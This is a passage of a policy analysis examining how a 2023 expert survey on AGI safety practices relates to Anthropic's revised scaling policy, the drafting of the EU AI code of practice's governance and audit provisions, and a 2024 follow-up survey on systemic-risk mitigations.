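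The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. Karnofsky had anticipated this complaint, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He is right that the policy was never irrevocable, but the exception in version 1.0 was narrow. Anthropic would have used it only after consulting governments, and only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe, not in response to ordinary commercial competition.

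The survey cannot show whether Anthropic's decision went against expert opinion. Statement 16 did not specify whether rivals would also pause, and some of the 47 respondents who agreed might have answered differently if it had. Participants in the survey's workshop had already noted that labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. Lab staff, who would have to carry out a pause, had also been less enthusiastic about the statement than other respondents.

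On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The decision came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

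Reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. Only a delay in training would clearly match statement 16, which concerns development, because a company that holds back a release can keep improving the model and using it internally.

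## The EU code of practice and later citations, 2024 to 2026

Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the survey, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code of practice. The code helps companies show that they comply with the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models.

Only the code's safety and security chapter overlaps with the survey. It covers only models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models that could have a significant impact across the EU. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model.

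The code was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate. The underlying legal duties are mandatory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, and following the code is not conclusive proof. The code still carries more legal weight than the British paper or the Seoul commitments, neither of which was backed by a law.

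### How the code was drafted

The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, chose 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. They began work in October 2024 and published a first draft on 14 November. A second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and a third in March 2025. The final text came about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline.

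Outsiders had many chances to influence the text. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues report in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also held workshops with AI companies and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

Anderljung and Anka Reuel were vice-chairs of Working Group 4, on governance. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group. In the first two drafts, the governance part covered who in a company is responsible for risk, how the company checks that it follows its own safety framework, when outsiders assess its models, and how it reports serious incidents. It also covered whistleblowers, notices to the AI Office, record-keeping and publication. Several of the survey's statements fall under these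 headings, so Anderljung worked on the part of the code where the survey was most relevant.

His role does not show which sentences he wrote. The final chapter names all nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups that worked on safety, without specifying what each contributed. He also brought other research to the role. The survey is one of 35 publications on his GovAI profile, and several others deal more directly with the code's subject matter, including papers on risk thresholds, how to grade companies' safety frameworks and how specific AI regulation should be.

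### Citations

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not cite the survey. It refers mostly to EU law and rarely to research. One exception is a RAND report on securing model weights, given as an example of guidance that a company's security measures might follow. As with the British paper, the survey's absence is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence.

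*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) does not cite the survey either. Its conclusion lists its sources as a review of existing best practices, the consultation, a workshop with companies, international agreements and, "most importantly", the AI Act itself. The international agreements include the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The survey could have influenced the code indirectly through one of these, but there is little evidence that it influenced the Seoul commitments.

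### Who is responsible for risk inside a company

The survey included statements on four ordinary tools of corporate risk management. The mean response was 1.4 for a board risk committee, 1.4 for a chief risk officer, 1.3 for an internal audit team and 1.0 for enterprise risk management (a company-wide system for handling risk). Schuett and colleagues noted in 2023 that the proposed AI Act did not explicitly mention these tools. The British government left the first three out of its Emerging Processes paper, and the survey team had found no lab that had any of them. Their appearance in the code is therefore more interesting than another call for red teaming.

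They entered the text in stages:

| Survey statement | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Board oversight, with a risk committee as an example | Named board members oversee risk, for example through an audit or risk committee | A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk |
| Chief risk officer | Responsibility at executive level, with no post named | Appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
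| Internal audit team | Not mentioned | An internal audit function that reports to the board members who oversee risk | A person or committee responsible for assurance, with support from internal audit or an equivalent |

The final chapter combines these posts into one structure. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive supports and monitors how the company manages those risks. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board or a similar independent body. A committee of that body oversees the whole structure. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler versions.

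The code requires companies to define responsibilities clearly at every level and to allocate them in a way that suits the organisation. A company that adopts this full structure, as appropriate to its risks, counts as meeting the requirement, but it can also comply in other ways. The survey's respondents had agreed that labs "should" have these posts, while the code leaves them optional.

The code's counterpart to enterprise risk management covers only systemic risks, whereas enterprise risk management would also cover a company's other risks, such as financial ones. Each company must write a safety and security framework that explains how it identifies, analyses and reduces systemic risks, and must review the framework at least once a year after placing a model on the market.

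### Where these rules came from

The commitment on responsibility in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) twice refers to the source of its structure, the Three Lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In that model, the first line is the managers who run the business and handle its risks. The second line gives them expert support and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management. The final chapter no longer names the model but keeps its divisions.

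The drafters said they had added so much detail since November in response to stakeholders who suggested stronger oversight, "such as internal audit functions", but they did not name those stakeholders. The first draft drew 354 submissions, and almost anyone familiar with risk management at large companies could have made the suggestion.

Banking regulation is another likely source. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires significant banks to have a risk committee of non-executive board members and an independent senior manager in charge of risk. Its definitions of "management body" and that body's "supervisory function" are very close to those in the code's glossary. The drafters themselves traced the term "management body" to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They were evidently adapting rules that European companies already followed.

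The AI Act gave the code's drafters a legal basis for treating a company's internal structure as part of its duty to reduce risk. Recital 114 of the final Act, which the first draft of the code quotes, mentions "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes", though it does not require a chief risk officer.

GovAI had also published work closer to the code than the survey was. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (December 2022), Jonas Schuett applied the auditors' model to AI companies and described how they could divide the roles. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (May 2023), he argued that an audit team independent of senior management could find weak risk practices and give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks. The survey listed a risk committee, a risk officer and an audit team as separate items, while the 2022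 paper dealt with how such roles fit together, which is what the code sets out. If GovAI's research contributed to this part of the code, Schuett's papers are a more likely source than the survey.

The survey's ratings would have given the drafters little reason to single out these posts as priorities. The mean ratings for the risk committee, the risk officer and internal audit are all close to the average for the whole list, and the mean for enterprise risk management is well below it.

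Anderljung's position still makes some contribution from GovAI plausible. He had helped survey experts about these exact posts, and he was a vice-chair of the group responsible for the section that recommended them. He could easily have supported the idea when stakeholders raised it, or proposed it himself. But he could also have pointed to the auditors' model, banking law and a colleague's papers, any of which would have been more useful for drafting than a survey showing that most respondents thought the posts were a good idea.

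### Audits, notices and thresholds

Nearly all the survey's respondents had supported third-party model audits, but the survey did not settle when audits should be compulsory, and people who commented on the code disagreed about this. Some wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others thought outside assessment should be entirely voluntary. AI companies warned that there were still few qualified assessors and that the rule could become, in effect, a system of government approval.

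In response, the second draft required a company to use outside assessors for a given risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If the company searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

Samwald and colleagues made outside evaluation the default in the final chapter, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The second covers a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must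 then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The final text also specifies that evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and usually at least 20 business days. The survey could have been used to argue that outside audits belonged in the code, but it did not address the exceptions, which were the subject of the dispute.

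The code also includes a version of notifying a state actor before deployment, one of the practices that respondents had rated lowest. Companies must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time they place it on the market, although the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives an interim report. This requirement most likely comes from the Act, which already requires companies to notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk.

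The first draft of the code, like the survey, covered near misses as well as actual incidents. The final chapter requires reports only of serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious damage to property. It still mentions near misses, but only as an example of background data that a report might include.

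The survey left out thresholds, but they are central to the final chapter. For each major risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level. GovAI's June 2024 paper on thresholds gave similar advice, but the drafters could have taken the idea from the company frameworks and the Seoul commitments, which already relied on thresholds.

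### The 2024 survey on systemic risks

Researchers have used the survey more openly than the code's drafters did. For example, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a second expert survey, designed partly to inform the code. The paper's six authors came from KU Leuven, GovAI, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. One of them, Noemi Dreksler, was the second author of the 2023 survey.

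The team asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination and bias. They rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and harmful discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible, and the team asked them for their reasons.

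Eight measures stood out:

| Measure | Agreed that it would be effective, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
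| Governance structures focused on risk | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

These figures are lower than the 98% agreement for audits and risk assessments in 2023, but Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should adopt a measure, while Uuk and colleagues asked whether it would work against a particular danger. In the latter survey, agreement on audits varied by 25 percentage points depending on the danger. Uuk and colleagues also asked experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them, so the results may overstate the effectiveness of measures that are hard to enforce.

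The second survey partly addresses the complaint that the first relied too heavily on AI company staff. Only 7.9% of its respondents came from industry, compared with almost half in 2023, yet audits and risk assessments before deployment still ranked near the top. Uuk and colleagues listed the shortage of industry respondents as a weakness of their study. The two samples had opposite biases but produced similar results. However, the surveys were not fully independent, because they shared an author and the second took some of its measures from the first.

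The 2024 paper by Uuk and colleagues cites the 2023 survey as a source for at least six measures, including audits, risk assessments, customer checks and the release of models in stages. For five of those six, they also cite the British Emerging Processes paper, so the survey was seldom their only source. In these citations, they use the survey as a list of practices and do not rely on its percentages.

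Second, Uuk and colleagues describe the 2023 survey in their introduction as the only earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices. They object that it dealt broadly with AGI instead of specific systemic risks, and that its purely numerical method could not show why experts held their views. Both criticisms are fair, and Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged the second. Uuk and colleagues do not mention in this passage how the 2023 team chose its respondents.

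Uuk and colleagues also asked experts about the governance roles, but only within a single measure that combined board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams with ethics boards and rules requiring several people to authorise a decision. Most experts supported the measure, which favours the general approach of the code's section on responsibility, but the result cannot show whether they valued a risk officer more than an ethics board.

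The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the code came out. Stakeholders had until 28 November to comment on that draft, so they could have used the findings before the drafters added the risk officer and internal audit in December. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the paper, was a vice-chair in the drafting, but he served in the group on transparency and copyright. According to a note in the paper, the research began before his appointment and was unrelated to it. The final safety and security chapter does not cite the paper.
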